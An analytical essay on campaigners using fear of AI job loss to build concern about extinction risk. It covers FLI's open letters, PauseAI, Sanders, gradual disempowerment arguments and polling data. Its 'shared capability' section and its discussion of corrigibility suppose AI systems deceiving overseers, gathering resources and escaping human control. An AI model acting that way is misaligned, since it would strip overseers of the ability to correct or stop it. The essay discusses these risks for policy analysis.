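# Using fear of job loss to build concern about catastrophic AI risk

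## What the job-loss appeal is and who makes it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because the systems act against human interests on their own. In 2023 the three most cited AI researchers and the chief executives of the biggest AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The campaign group ControlAI reprints the statement in *Extinction from AI*. In September 2026 the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

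Neither warning mentions employment, but many people who worry about AI think of their jobs well before they think of extinction, and some campaigners have decided to start with jobs. A job-loss appeal uses AI's threat to jobs to build concern about catastrophic risk, or support for policy to address it. For example, a campaigner might tell an accountant that the companies trying to automate her job are also building something they cannot control, and that she should support a law to stop them.

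A text can cover both layoffs and large-scale danger without making this appeal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* runs an item on job cuts at Amazon, Meta and Block directly above one on the Pentagon's automated targeting. It reports both as news about automation, and does not claim that the layoffs make the weapons more dangerous or ask readers who fear for their jobs to do anything about weapons.

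A stronger argument is that job loss could help cause the catastrophe. Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover. In their account, economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural changes alter economic and political behavior, so losses in one area deepen losses in the others until nobody can reverse them. They consider this permanent loss of influence a catastrophe in itself. If Kulveit et al. are right, the replacement of workers is an early stage of that catastrophe, so an accountant who fears for her job already fears part of it.

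A campaigner might recruit laid-off workers because they are angry and they vote, even while believing that layoffs have no bearing on whether AI kills everyone. For this to work, either hearing about jobs must make people more worried about catastrophe ("carry-over"), or they must support the same law for reasons of their own. Evidence that automation erodes democracy can't establish that a leaflet about jobs makes anyone fear extinction, and a leaflet's success doesn't prove that job loss makes catastrophe more likely.

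The full appeal has four parts, and People's World's *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*, an article about the activist group PauseAI on a left-wing labor news site, has at least the beginnings of all of them:

- **A worry people already have.** The article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, and a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about half of entry-level white-collar jobs.
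- **A claimed link.** David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, tells readers that "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power." Chief executives, he adds, will defer to AI or lose their own posts to it.
- **A request for policy.** PauseAI wants a global pause on AI development.
- **An alliance to press for it.** This part is only implicit, in the activists' making their case to a labor readership.

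Any of these can be wrong even if the others are right. Even if the accountant has good reason to fear for her job and the link to catastrophe is sound, a pause on training new models could still let her employer replace her with a model it already has.

### How three open letters join work and catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, has backed three open letters that discuss both work and catastrophe. Their wording varies considerably.

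The earliest example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which had more than 27,000 signatures within two months. The signatories ask four questions. The first is whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and the second is "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The last two are about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and "loss of control of our civilization". The order suggests escalation, but the letter never claims that automating jobs leads to loss of control. It mentions the two dangers side by side, as separate reasons to stop.

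The signatories also asked for little that would help workers. They wanted AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause did not apply to the use of systems already on the market, so a company that had begun to replace copywriters with GPT-4 could continue. The signatories came closest to asking for help for workers at the end of a list of governance measures, where they called for well-resourced institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions" that AI would cause.

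In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute followed with a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Jobs come up only in a context note above this demand, which lists concerns from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" through lost freedoms and national security to "potential human extinction".

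The press release puts more emphasis on work. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (which the institute's site now dates later than the statement), Hardin (2026) writes of concerns "beginning with economic displacement". He also quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, attacking AI "designed to replace people". "Beginning with" puts displacement first in a list but doesn't name it as a cause. Aguirre also says that many people want powerful AI tools for science, medicine and productivity. But productivity tools are what threaten many workers' jobs, and a ban on superintelligence would still allow those tools.

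The third letter, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is the first to present job loss as a step towards people losing power. A coalition drafted it at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The preamble describes a "race to replace" in which machines take over from humans as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles", while power concentrates in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". This outcome is vaguer than the one in 2025. The word "extinction" does not appear in the preamble or the 33 principles, and the declaration covers catastrophic risk through specific demands for a prohibition on superintelligence, mandatory off-switches, and a ban on systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown.

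For workers, the declaration contains two broad principles, that prosperity from AI "should be shared broadly" and that decisions about AI's role in transforming work require democratic support. It has nothing on layoffs, wages, retraining or a union's say over the software an employer brings in. It includes much stronger protections for children, with mandatory testing of chatbots before release and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children.

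The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI's 2023 list of prominent signatories had been mostly professors, founders and executives, with no unions. In FLI's copy of the declaration, signatories agree only "with the spirit" of its principles. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes FLI's Aguirre saying that AI companies will "wreak havoc on the economy by eliminating jobs" and concentrate power in a handful of billionaires. It also reports an FLI advertising campaign of up to $8 million, already running in five states, aimed at people who feel AI's effects in their own lives.

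### Why campaigners turned to the public

For years the AI safety movement, a loose network of researchers, donors and nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk, seldom addressed the public, so it had little use for the job-loss appeal. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. People trained with this money went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

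Persuading a few officials looked like a better use of time than persuading a whole electorate, because officials draft the rules. Publicity also seemed dangerous, since talk of superintelligence might tempt somebody to build it first. That had arguably happened once already. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article published in spring 2026, says that Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, written as a warning, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Many in the field also worried that everyday concerns such as jobs would displace extinction risk in any eventual law.

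Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the quiet approach with winning a transparency regime in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to dilute and delay its act. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of pro-AI campaign funds, has also reported raising more than $75 million, and a small group whose main asset is expertise has no obvious way to counter that.

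An early attempt at street protest showed that the job-loss appeal still had far to go. In March 2026, demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. AI-generated coverage showed a dense crowd around a woman in front of a "SAVE OUR JOBS" banner, but Transformer reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended, and that their signs more often had messages like "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER".

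John Sherman wants the movement to use fear of job loss to build concern about extinction from AI. A former television producer from Baltimore, he came to the subject through a 2023 magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on it. He now runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains the danger to people outside the field. "My primary concern is x-risk," he told Transformer, referring to existential risk, but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He tells advocates who refuse that they are "stuck."

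Sherman illustrates his approach with an imaginary Ohio family. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his white-collar job, and the daughter talks of leaving college for construction. The family might also worry about the data center going up behind the neighborhood school, or about what the teenage son is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would use all of these worries to draw people toward concern about extinction, and he is candid that this is purely recruitment, at least with a reporter who covers the field. His approach can work even if the father's job has nothing to do with extinction, as long as the father stays engaged when the subject moves beyond jobs. Sherman's only evidence that he would is that direct appeals about extinction have failed.

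Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at Humans First, an advocacy group that also signed the 2026 declaration, makes a different argument. He calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers "symptoms" of one problem, which is that unaccountable investors and executives are gathering enormous power in their companies. He sees extinction risk as part of the same problem. On his view, a worker who fights layoffs is already fighting the right opponent, even if she never thinks about superintelligence. McCoy therefore asks less of her than Sherman does, but his argument doesn't address the possibility that a company fully accountable to its workers and to voters could still build a system that nobody knows how to control.

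McCoy's second reason is that he thinks AI safety can match the industry's money and political influence only by allying with groups that have power of their own, never by persuasion. He defends left-wing organizers' rule of putting the most affected people at the center because "those are the people that are going to fight the hardest." He says that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction will not bring hundreds of people to a protest.

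Other groups have turned to social media. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley for established video creators, requires that 60% of a fellow's output during the program deal with AI's effects on society. Videos about either workplace automation or catastrophe count toward that share. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women, many of them in Africa or the African diaspora. FLI has funded 30 media projects. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew about 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Those figures measure reach, but a viewer who follows a creator for advice about work may well never see a video about losing control of AI, and the fellowship doesn't require fellows to make one.

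Some of the same people warn directly that AI could kill everyone, without first raising issues such as job loss. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who spoke at the fellowship's closing event, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," and finds that they want to hear more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and no jobs campaign had prepared that audience. Sherman's claim that direct warnings don't work is harder to defend now than it was in the spring.

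### Bernie Sanders

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and the most powerful speaker to join the two concerns, started with job loss rather than catastrophic risk. He has spent his career on inequality and labor, and his AI campaign began with a report from his office. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025) estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including 89% of fast-food jobs. In a Senate speech that December, which Common Dreams covered in *Who Will Be in Charge?*, he asked how people without an income would feed their families. By then he had also held an event with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

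In February 2026, Sanders met in Berkeley with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book on superintelligence is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same month, he told students at Stanford that the matter went beyond economics. If AI does much of the work that people do, he asked, "what becomes of human beings?" (The Almanac, 2026). The question can be about wages, purpose, or survival, and a listener can move from one to another without noticing.

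By April Sanders was hosting a panel on existential risk at the Capitol. One guest, the physicist Max Tegmark of FLI, told him that companies are trying to build systems that would outperform humans at every job, and that they don't know how to control them, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Tegmark traced job loss and loss of control to the same capability, linking them more closely than FLI's 2023 letter had. Sanders also continued to raise labor concerns. *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, from his office, records a 2026 event at which union leaders called AI "a worker's issue". But some critics of the AI industry thought his focus on existential risk was a mistake. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast on AI hype, presented the panel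 as the latest stop in his "descent into doomerism".

In September Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as the first such call from a prominent American politician. On December 2 he declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, which had no legal force because only a president can declare one. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he opened with the survival of the human race and later listed millions of lost jobs alongside privacy, children and democracy. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, lists the economy and job security first and the future of humanity last, as his ultimate concern. In both accounts, fourteen months after the jobs report, job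 loss had become an additional reason for the ban rather than the main one.

This separates Sanders from Sherman. Nobody could accuse him of taking up workers' concerns to serve another cause, and a union member who comes to worry about extinction through him is following someone who also started with layoffs. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, describes a political strategy built around human survival. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when, as Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, he will have a Senate majority behind him.

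## Four claimed links between job loss and catastrophe

Tegmark links job loss to catastrophe through what the machines can do, Krueger through the power that workers lose, and McCoy through the companies behind both. A fourth argument is that mass unemployment would destabilize society and so make other disasters more likely. These arguments rest on different facts, and each justifies telling a worried worker something different, even though they will sound like one argument when a speaker goes through them quickly.

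### Shared capability

Tegmark's argument begins with the companies' stated goal. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Its rivals have made similar claims, according to Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what such a system would do to ordinary people. From there the argument runs as follows:

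1. Economically valuable work includes negotiating contracts, running companies and managing large budgets for years at a time.
2. A system that does this work well can make long plans, judge what other people know and want, and get hold of money and equipment.
3. A system would need the same abilities to deceive its overseers and gather resources against their wishes.
4. A company that automates nearly all work will therefore have built a system capable of escaping human control.
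5. Rising job loss shows that companies are getting close.

The first three steps are hard to fault. A negotiator who can't conceal her lowest price is bad at her job, so automating negotiation means automating some concealment. Step 4 concerns only ability. To show that the system is dangerous, a speaker also has to argue that it might pursue something its makers didn't intend, and job loss is irrelevant to that argument.

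Step 5 is the one that matters to workers, and it can mislead them in both directions. Suppose a translation agency replaces its staff with a system that only turns German manuals into English. The translators lose their income, but the system can't plan or open a bank account, and the layoffs don't show that anyone is close to building one that can. Something like this has already happened. *Position* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025), which argues that AI safety should prioritize the future of work, cites a finding that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when it was not capable of taking over anything.

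In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue that rapid automation should arrive before any model can threaten humanity's survival, because advanced AI costs too much to develop without a business case. Investors want to see sales before they pay for the next model, so companies have to release products as they go. Sterri and Skjelbred are answering the objection that a dangerous model could exist before anyone loses a job to it. For example, a laboratory could have a model that can plan for months and break into computer networks, but still be testing it in-house, before any employer has bought it.

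That is a reasonable guess about funding, but a company could sell last year's model to pay for this year's, and keep this year's for internal use. Employers are also slow to adopt AI. Drago and Laine list regulation, high costs, union pressure and skeptical managers as possible causes of delay, and they expect some companies to put off layoffs until a recession or a bad quarter. Layoffs are evidence of approaching danger only to the extent that they would be less likely if no danger were near. If translators would lose the same amount of work whether dangerous systems were two years away or fifty, their losses aren't evidence for either timeline.

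Which jobs AI replaces is better evidence of dangerous capabilities than how many it replaces. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers from the bottom of the company hierarchy up. Employers first stop hiring juniors, then lay off managers, and at the most speculative stage a few companies run without any human staff. Work that requires long-term planning seems harder to automate, so replacing executives would be much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability than replacing copywriters. But by then, researchers could already have tested the model directly for planning and deception.

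So a speaker can truthfully tell an accountant that a company trying to build a machine that can do every job is trying to build one that could get out of control. But he can't truthfully say that her own layoff is a sign the company is heading there, particularly if ordinary bookkeeping software now does her work.

### Lost bargaining power

Krueger's remark about labor and power summarizes an argument that Kulveit et al. made in January 2025. They assume that machines come to outcompete people in almost every role society needs filled. Employers then stop hiring people, and people also drop out of economic decisions, because a manager who insists on approving everything slows the company down. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and the material that spreads best may not be good for its audience.

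A government that doesn't need its citizens' labor then has little incentive to give them a voice. It can also use AI to influence how they think and behave, which makes it harder for them to organize. People who can't earn, organize or vote effectively can't reverse the process. Humans need a lot of resources to live well, so Kulveit et al. think extinction is plausible even if no machine ever attacks anyone.

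Unlike most warnings about AI, this argument can apply even if every system does exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit et al. hold that alignment, making individual systems follow their designers' intentions, would not be enough, because the problem comes from what companies and governments have reason to do once they can manage without people. Hazra and colleagues borrow this point and distinguish between the direct control people have over society when they vote or choose what to buy and the indirect control they have because institutions need them to take part. For example, a government that wants to clear a village needs clerks to draw up the orders and drivers to turn up, and some of them may refuse. If software does both jobs, that check on the government is gone.

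Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful institutions look after ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and they can threaten an institution's hold on power, by voting or revolt. The first reason explains much of what citizens like about modern states, such as schools, roads and honest courts, which make a population more productive and so more taxable. It also explains why technology companies have offered programmers free meals and laundry.

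AGI would remove that first reason. Drago and Laine compare the result to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Rulers who can sell oil don't need an educated public to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it doesn't run out and because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries. They also think companies wouldn't need human customers, since landowners, energy suppliers and AI companies could trade only with one another.

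A standard objection from economics is that people will find other work. Hazra and colleagues fairly summarize the argument that automation has tended to raise output and with it the demand for labor, and that the Industrial Revolution ruined artisans but created new industries. Drago and Laine answer with a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the remaining tasks. They also point out that people can't accept a wage too low to feed themselves, while AI systems have no such limit.

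But in another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, which Drago and Laine mention in a caption, the share of tasks that machines can't do falls sharply and then levels off, and wages fall but later recover. The bargaining-power argument therefore holds only if automation is close to complete, and layoffs at banks and advertising agencies wouldn't be enough to remove workers' bargaining power.

### A treasury that stops needing workers

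Government revenue figures illustrate the incentive. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%.

A hypothetical country collects $100 billion a year in taxes. Companies pay $11.5 billion of this and, for simplicity, the rest comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. If all the workers strike for a month, the treasury loses more than $7 billion, plus the tax on any profits the companies fail to make, so the finance minister will listen to the union leaders. She also has a financial reason to pay for training. If a program costs $1 billion and adds $4 billion to its graduates' career earnings, a 30% tax rate brings in $1.2 billion, a net gain of $200 million for the treasury.

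AI companies then take over most of the work, and the country's revenue comes to resemble Saudi Arabia's, with $75 billion from AI companies and $25 billion from everyone else. A month-long strike now costs about $2 billion, and the machines keep running during it. The training program adds only $1 billion to its graduates' earnings because few employers want them. The treasury gets back $300 million and loses $700 million. If a power station for a data center also costs $1 billion but brings in $1.5 billion in tax, a minister who cares only about revenue will build the power station. Drago and Laine make the same point about teachers, arguing that parents will still want a human in the classroom but the state will have no financial reason to fund the school.

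This country collects as much revenue as before and could easily pay for the training or send everyone a check. But the treasury no longer has a financial reason to help its citizens, so they must rely on the minister's fear of losing an election. Drago and Laine add that countries compete, so one that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that doesn't. A lot therefore depends on whether the minister cares only about revenue, and the evidence from oil states on this is mixed.

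### Whether people could keep power without work

Drago and Laine give the best counterexamples to their own argument, Norway and Oman. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. It had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil. Oman was not a democracy, and its resource income per head was about the same as Equatorial Guinea's, slightly above $8,000. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while those in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

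The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would carry over to AI. A ruler who gives in to threats can change his mind later, and one with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones might have little to fear from a revolt. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. Their cases support a warning that countries with weak institutions are in danger if AI money arrives before they can improve those institutions. The cases don't show that every state would abandon its people once it stopped needing their taxes.

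Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit et al. describe a society sliding into disaster while hardly anyone fights back. In their account, every feedback makes the slide worse. Jedlička finds this implausible because people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who believe AI will make them powerless can strike and vote against it while they still have some power. The job-loss appeal is an attempt to start the resistance that Jedlička finds missing from Kulveit et al.'s account.

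He claims only that the resistance could change the course of events, not that it would win. Kulveit et al. also have a partial answer, since they expect AI to make organizing harder. If both are right, workers should use their leverage early.

The critical post *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues instead that a gradual loss of influence is less urgent than a sudden AI takeover. People may notice a sudden takeover too late to respond, whereas a gradual loss gives them time to understand it and get help from powerful AI. The post also argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because such systems might be less selfish and more competent than the people now in charge.

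Other critics think a technical fix would be enough. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* says that corrigibility, which roughly means that people can correct a system or switch it off, would solve the problem. Competition could undermine this solution. Suppose one company tells its AI to win customers by any legal means that work, and a rival tells its AI to do the same but keep a human in charge of every large decision. If the human slows the rival down, the first company may drive it out of business, even though both systems would have obeyed an order to stop.

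However, shareholders and directors have strong selfish reasons to resist any arrangement that takes away their power, and they might succeed. That would prevent rule by machines, but it would not help employees who own little or none of the company.

Ordinary people could share in that protection if they owned enough of the AI economy to live on its dividends. They would then depend much more on the state to enforce their property rights. If their shares became worthless in a world without jobs, they couldn't earn a living by working, as someone who loses her savings can today. People can also keep formal ownership after losing control. Britain's tax office, for example, collects money in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends it. However, English kings lost much of that say through civil war and revolution, which fits Jedlička's expectation of open conflict better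 than a gradual loss of control that nobody resists.

A speaker who relies on Kulveit et al. can tell the accountant that losing her job is part of the catastrophe, provided he adds that the loss becomes permanent only if machines take over nearly all work. Drago and Laine offer weaker support for this claim, because in one of their bad outcomes a small class of owners rules indefinitely. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it wouldn't be a loss of human control to machines. They do mention extinction as the worst case.

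A speaker who uses this argument can't treat the accountant's income as a side issue. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps routes to disaster, includes worker displacement as a step toward gradual loss of control, after which people can't afford basic needs. Much of the prevention it recommends is therefore social and involves managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. They also want individuals to control their own systems and democratic institutions to become stronger. A pause on training larger models would achieve none of this by itself, though it might allow more time for it.

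### Instability

Unemployment could also contribute to a catastrophe by causing anger and disorder, even if people kept their votes and the economy later recovered. Sterri and Skjelbred want to use labor unrest to win a ban on AI, and they raise this problem as a drawback of their own plan. They describe three ways it could happen.

- **Misuse.** The risk that somebody uses AI for mass murder depends on how available the technology is and on how many skilled people are willing to use it that way. Sudden unemployment among the highly educated could increase that number.
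- **Authoritarian rule.** Economic shocks can bring authoritarians to power, and governments of that kind may be less willing to cooperate on controlling AI.
- **War.** Unstable countries and rising international tension make nuclear war and engineered pandemics more likely, whether or not AI plays any direct part.

In a related scenario from Kasirzadeh, as Jedlička summarizes it, economic destabilization is one of several harms, along with manipulation, surveillance and attacks on digital security. None of them would be fatal alone, but together they weaken institutions until a chain of failures causes an irreversible collapse. Hazra and colleagues place their own concerns within this kind of scenario, arguing that falling shared prosperity and unequal access to AI could feed polarization, with effects that look short-term at first but later cascade.

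This kind of argument depends on several uncertain events all happening. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rapid mass unemployment, a 20% chance that it then brings authoritarians to power in a country that matters, and a 10% chance that their rule wrecks an agreement that would have prevented a catastrophe. Multiplying these invented figures gives 1%, which is high for a catastrophe, and other routes would add to it. Kasirzadeh would also say that the harms reinforce one another, so treating each chain separately makes the total too low. But halving each of the three estimates gives only 0.125%, and nobody has the data to say which set of numbers is better.

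The link between job loss and misuse is particularly hard to defend because the most worrying AI systems would weaken it. A laid-off biologist is more dangerous than a laid-off cashier because she knows how to handle a virus. As AI gets better at supplying that knowledge, the cashier becomes more dangerous too, and it matters less whether biologists have jobs.

Unrest can also push politics in more than one direction. Voters who have lost their jobs might elect an authoritarian, or a government that regulates AI and taxes the companies that sell it. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance applies to Kasirzadeh as much as to Kulveit et al. However, he still expects serious social conflict rather than a calm transition.

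On this basis a speaker can say that governments should prepare for mass unemployment because desperate societies are dangerous. The same argument applies to unemployment from any other cause, including a stock market crash after a sudden ban on AI development. Hazra and colleagues call for better unemployment insurance, wider safety nets and retraining. These are the obvious remedies, and all of them could prevent some of the desperation without restricting AI laboratories. This is the most practical of the four arguments for the accountant, but it does little to help a campaigner move her concern from layoffs to superintelligence.

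### A shared cause

McCoy argues that a few companies are racing to build more capable AI, and that the race gives them reason both to automate as much work as possible, since that is most profitable, and to cut corners on safety, since careful testing takes time. Anyone who objects to either result therefore has grounds to oppose the race. The argument does not require a forecast about wages or revolutions.

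Hazra and colleagues come close to this in their discussion of technical debt, the long-term problems caused by choosing a quick fix over a sound one. They argue that the race between leading developers leads to rushed releases and poor testing, and also makes jobs insecure. But the harms they attribute to rushed releases are mostly biased answers, false information and misuse in fields such as medicine and law. A campaigner who cites them on extinction has to add his own argument that rushed releases could cause it.

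The connection also depends on circumstances. A careful company with no competitors could test every model for years and still sell software that replaced accountants. A military laboratory could build an uncontrollable system without eliminating any civilian jobs. Even today there are two races, one among laboratories to build the best model and one among employers to cut costs with whatever models are for sale. The accountant's immediate opponent is her employer, who may never have thought about superintelligence. McCoy could reply that the laboratories sell her employer the software and encourage its use, which is fair as long as the models come from the companies he is campaigning against.

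A speaker who relies on the shared cause can argue that he and the accountant should work together to restrain a common opponent, but this doesn't make her fear for her job a reason to fear extinction. Similarly, workers at a factory that underpays them and poisons a river may well join the fishermen in suing the owner, but their low wages aren't evidence that the river is poisoned.

People who share an opponent may still want different things, as the recommendations in *Position* show. Hazra and colleagues reject the view that AI safety should deal only with catastrophic risk. They see some logic in slowing AI down but doubt that a slowdown would last, since development could move elsewhere. They would rather have a fair system for paying the writers and artists whose work trains the models, and more competition for the largest companies. They also want researchers to concentrate on open-weight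 models, which anyone can download and run, so that a few corporations don't control the technology. But they note that developers seldom withdraw a model once it is on the internet. For someone who fears misuse, a powerful model that anyone can download and nobody can recall is close to the worst outcome. The accountant's allies would have to settle that disagreement before they could write a bill together.

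## What surveys and message tests show

Sherman's plan depends on what the Ohio father thinks about extinction after somebody talks to him about his job. Researchers have asked the public many questions about AI, but very few bear on that.

Suppose a pollster calls the accountant. He can ask whether she worries that AI will eliminate jobs or end humanity. This measures stated worry, and she can say yes to both without giving anything up. He can also measure salience by asking her to pick the most important problems facing the country and seeing whether she includes AI. If he shows her several leaflets and asks which one would make her sign a petition, he measures her preference among messages.

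Carry-over, meaning whether fear of job loss increases concern about catastrophe, is harder to measure. The pollster has to give a leaflet about jobs to a randomly chosen half of the sample, for example, and then ask everyone about catastrophe. If the people who read the leaflet are more afraid, the leaflet caused the difference. Campaigners often cite results on worry, salience or preference as if they measured carry-over.

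### Stated worry in 2026

The clearest comparison comes from an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which asked the same people to rate several dangers from the growth of AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Hacking ranked highest at 73%, and 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That loss is close to what Kulveit et al. fear, although respondents may have been thinking of students who rely on chatbots to write essays.

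Fear for jobs is also less partisan than fear of extinction. Majorities in every party, age group and income group saw a high risk to jobs, whereas 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The political divide over extinction is new. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by September 2026. Three years of warnings had raised concern among liberals but not conservatives. A campaigner who needs Republican votes therefore has a good reason to talk about jobs, even if doing so never makes anyone fear extinction.

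The share of Americans who fear that AI could cause human extinction varies widely with the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In October, 33% called the risk high. These results don't contradict one another, because people can be concerned about something they consider improbable. But a campaigner can make extinction look like a minority concern or a majority one by choosing which figure to quote.

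The September polls also came soon after Coxon's resignation post, so they don't show how much of the worry he caused and how much was already there.

Some evidence suggests that fear of job loss and fear of extinction don't depend much on each other. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had risen since March of that year, while the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry had fallen. If fear of layoffs were the main source of fear of extinction, both should have fallen. This evidence is weak, since other news could have raised fear of extinction over the same months, but it's the opposite of what Sherman would hope to see.

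### Salience

Stated worry matters little to a politician if voters don't act on it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between May 29 and June 3, in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues, and 25% of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list.

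These three figures suggest that believing AI will probably kill everyone made voters hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority, which is worse for campaigners than the headline finding. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then only about 2% both thought it likely and ranked AI. That is roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction. About 4% of all voters ranked AI without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the remaining 73%. Rounding makes both estimates imprecise.

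This is a problem for Sherman even if his plan works. If a message about layoffs persuaded millions of people that AI could cause extinction, they might join the quarter of voters who already believe this but vote on other issues. They may think the danger is decades away, or that no politician can do anything about it.

Americans fear some other effects of AI more than job loss. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports spring 2026 data from Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears. AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, while AI replacing people at work ranked between 19th and 25th. The ranking doesn't quite measure salience, because people can be very frightened of something without thinking it the country's most urgent problem. Still, campaigners who start with jobs may be starting with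 the wrong worry.

Both surveys predate the events of September, and how much people care about an issue can change quickly. But *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* distinguishes anxiety about AI, which is widespread, from a backlash, in which voters demand specific and punitive policies. It argues that American politics usually takes a long time to move from anxiety to backlash.

### Whose jobs people worry about

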